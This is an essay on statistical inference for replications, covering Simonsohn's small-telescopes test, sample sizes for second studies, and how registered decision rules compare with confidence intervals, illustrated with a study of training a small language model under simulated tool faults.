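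Reducing the held-out standard error to 2.5 gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between the two estimates, still not significant, even though that sample rules out a 10-point interaction. The comparison is weak however large the held-out sample is, because the development estimate is imprecise. Hedges and Schauer show that a test of whether two studies differ has less power than either study had to find an effect, and that one replication can't settle whether they differ unless both studies have exceptionally high power, such as 98%. A significant difference would also be hard to interpret, because the development estimate was selected for being large. The held-out estimate alone is a better basis for a claim about the size of the interaction.

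### Small telescopes

Sometimes there is no agreed smallest effect of interest, for example when a team tests a pattern from someone else's paper. In *Small telescopes* (2015), Simonsohn suggests taking the threshold from the original study. The title refers to an analogy with astronomy. If someone claims to have found a planet with a small telescope and astronomers see nothing there with a much larger one, the planet might still exist, but the small telescope could hardly have detected it.

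The test is whether the replication's estimate is significantly smaller than the effect that would have given the original study 33% power, which Simonsohn calls d33%. This effect is about 1.53 of the original study's standard errors, because if the true effect were that size, a third of estimates would exceed 1.96 standard errors. For a development sample with a standard error of 7 points, d33% is 10.7 points.

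The development sample had a one-in-three chance of detecting an interaction of 10.7 points, and the held-out estimate is 4 points. The test is one-sided, so the upper limit is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate. If the standard error is 5 points, the limit is 12.2 points, which is above 10.7, so the result is uninformative. If the standard error is 2.5 points, the limit is 8.1 points, so any interaction is too small for the development sample to have had even a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

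Simonsohn also recommends making the second sample 2.5 times as large as the original, which gives this test about 80% power if the true effect is zero. A sample 3.5 times as large gives nearly 90%. With 30% discordant pairs, a standard error of 7 points corresponds to 122 independent pairs per subgroup, so the second sample needs about 306 per subgroup. This number doesn't depend on the effect observed in the development sample, so it is the same whether that sample was lucky or unlucky. Simonsohn's *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (2013) shows that if original studies have 50% power, replications designed for 80% power using published estimates actually have 51%.

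When the data are clustered, the multiplier applies to the number of tasks, not the number of runs. The replication in *Does learning more about others impact liking them?* applied the multiplier to the 289 participants suggested by its power calculation, rather than to the original sample size, and rounded the resulting 723 up to 800. That choice is cautious, but Simonsohn's 80% figure doesn't apply to a sample size chosen this way.

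The threshold depends on the first study's precision, which is a weakness when that study was small. The invented development sample has a standard error of 11.5 points, so its d33% is 17.6 points, which is larger than its own estimate of 15. A held-out estimate could be significantly below 17.6 and still be consistent with a 12-point interaction, which would matter to users. The correct conclusion would then be that the development sample was too small to support the claim, and that the pattern may or may not exist. Researchers should use a smallest effect of interest if they can state one, and the small-telescopes approach only if they can't.

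A large second sample may also find an effect that is significantly above zero but significantly below d33%. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* treats a replication as successful only if its effect is significant and large enough for the original study to have detected, and allows for mixed results when the criteria disagree. The estimate of 5 points with a standard error of 2 is mixed because it is significantly above zero but its upper limit, 8.3, is below d33%.

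### When the registered rule and the interval disagree

A registered rule decides the verdict even when another reasonable rule would reverse it. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) provides an example, though from training rather than subgroup analysis. Sakib trained a small language model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office where tool calls sometimes failed. The model made eight attempts at each request and learned from which ones did better. Usually, each attempt meets its own random faults, so one may do better just because it was luckier. The study tested whether it helps to give all eight attempts the same schedule of faults, so that differences depend more on what the model did.

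Sakib trained models with three random seeds under each design and registered the rules on 8 September 2026. The main rule for training under tool faults required the shared schedules to raise the success rate, averaged over training, by at least 3 points, with a gain for every seed. A second rule covered recovery when the first attempt at every database change fails, and required an average gain of at least 5 points, again with a gain for every seed.

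| Registered test | Difference for each seed | Average | 95% interval | Verdict under the registered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning under tool faults | +5.4, −0.2, +5.9 points | +3.7 points | −0.4 to +7.8 | Failed |
| Recovery from failed changes | +7.3, +1.6, +7.3 points | +5.4 points | −1.0 to +12.2 | Passed |

The learning test failed because one seed was 0.2 points below zero. The recovery test passed on its point estimate, although its interval includes zero. Relative to its uncertainty, the learning result is slightly stronger than the recovery result, and both would be inconclusive under a rule based on intervals. Sakib still followed the registered rules and reported the intervals beside the verdicts. This was right, because a researcher who could switch rules after seeing the results could have claimed success on either test.

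Requiring every seed to be positive is a weak safeguard against chance, because three seeds would all be positive one time in eight even with no real effect. The requirement can also reject real effects. If the true gain in learning were 3.7 points and seeds varied as much as these three did, at least one of the three would be negative about 36% of the time. Adding more seeds would make the estimate more precise, but it would also raise the chance that at least one is negative and the study fails the test.

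The recovery rule sets a minimum estimate but ignores the estimate's uncertainty. If there were no real effect and the uncertainty were what Sakib reports, the average would still reach at least 5 points about 7% of the time, before accounting for the requirement on individual seeds. A less precise study would reach the minimum by chance more often.

Passing the test also depends on including a pilot run. Sakib disclosed in the registration that the first seed's run with shared schedules had already finished. Without that seed, the average gain in recovery falls to about 4.5 points and the test fails. The other two seeds are too few to settle the question, but they are the only ones whose runs both came after the registration.

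In one of Sakib's other two tests, the fault was in the grading, so correct work sometimes received no credit. Shared schedules changed the average success rate during training by 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 3.3. Sakib calls this inconclusive rather than evidence of no effect. That description is accurate, but only barely, because the interval just includes a gain of 3 points, the registered minimum.

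The remaining test was whether shared schedules made the model worse at handling kinds of fault that were absent from its training. Sakib registered 3 points as the largest acceptable loss. The model did 2.3 points better with them on average, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 5.2. A 90% interval is usual for this kind of test because only the lower end matters, and the chance of error at that end is 5%. The interval excludes a 3-point loss for the two new kinds of fault that Sakib tested, but it doesn't establish an improvement.
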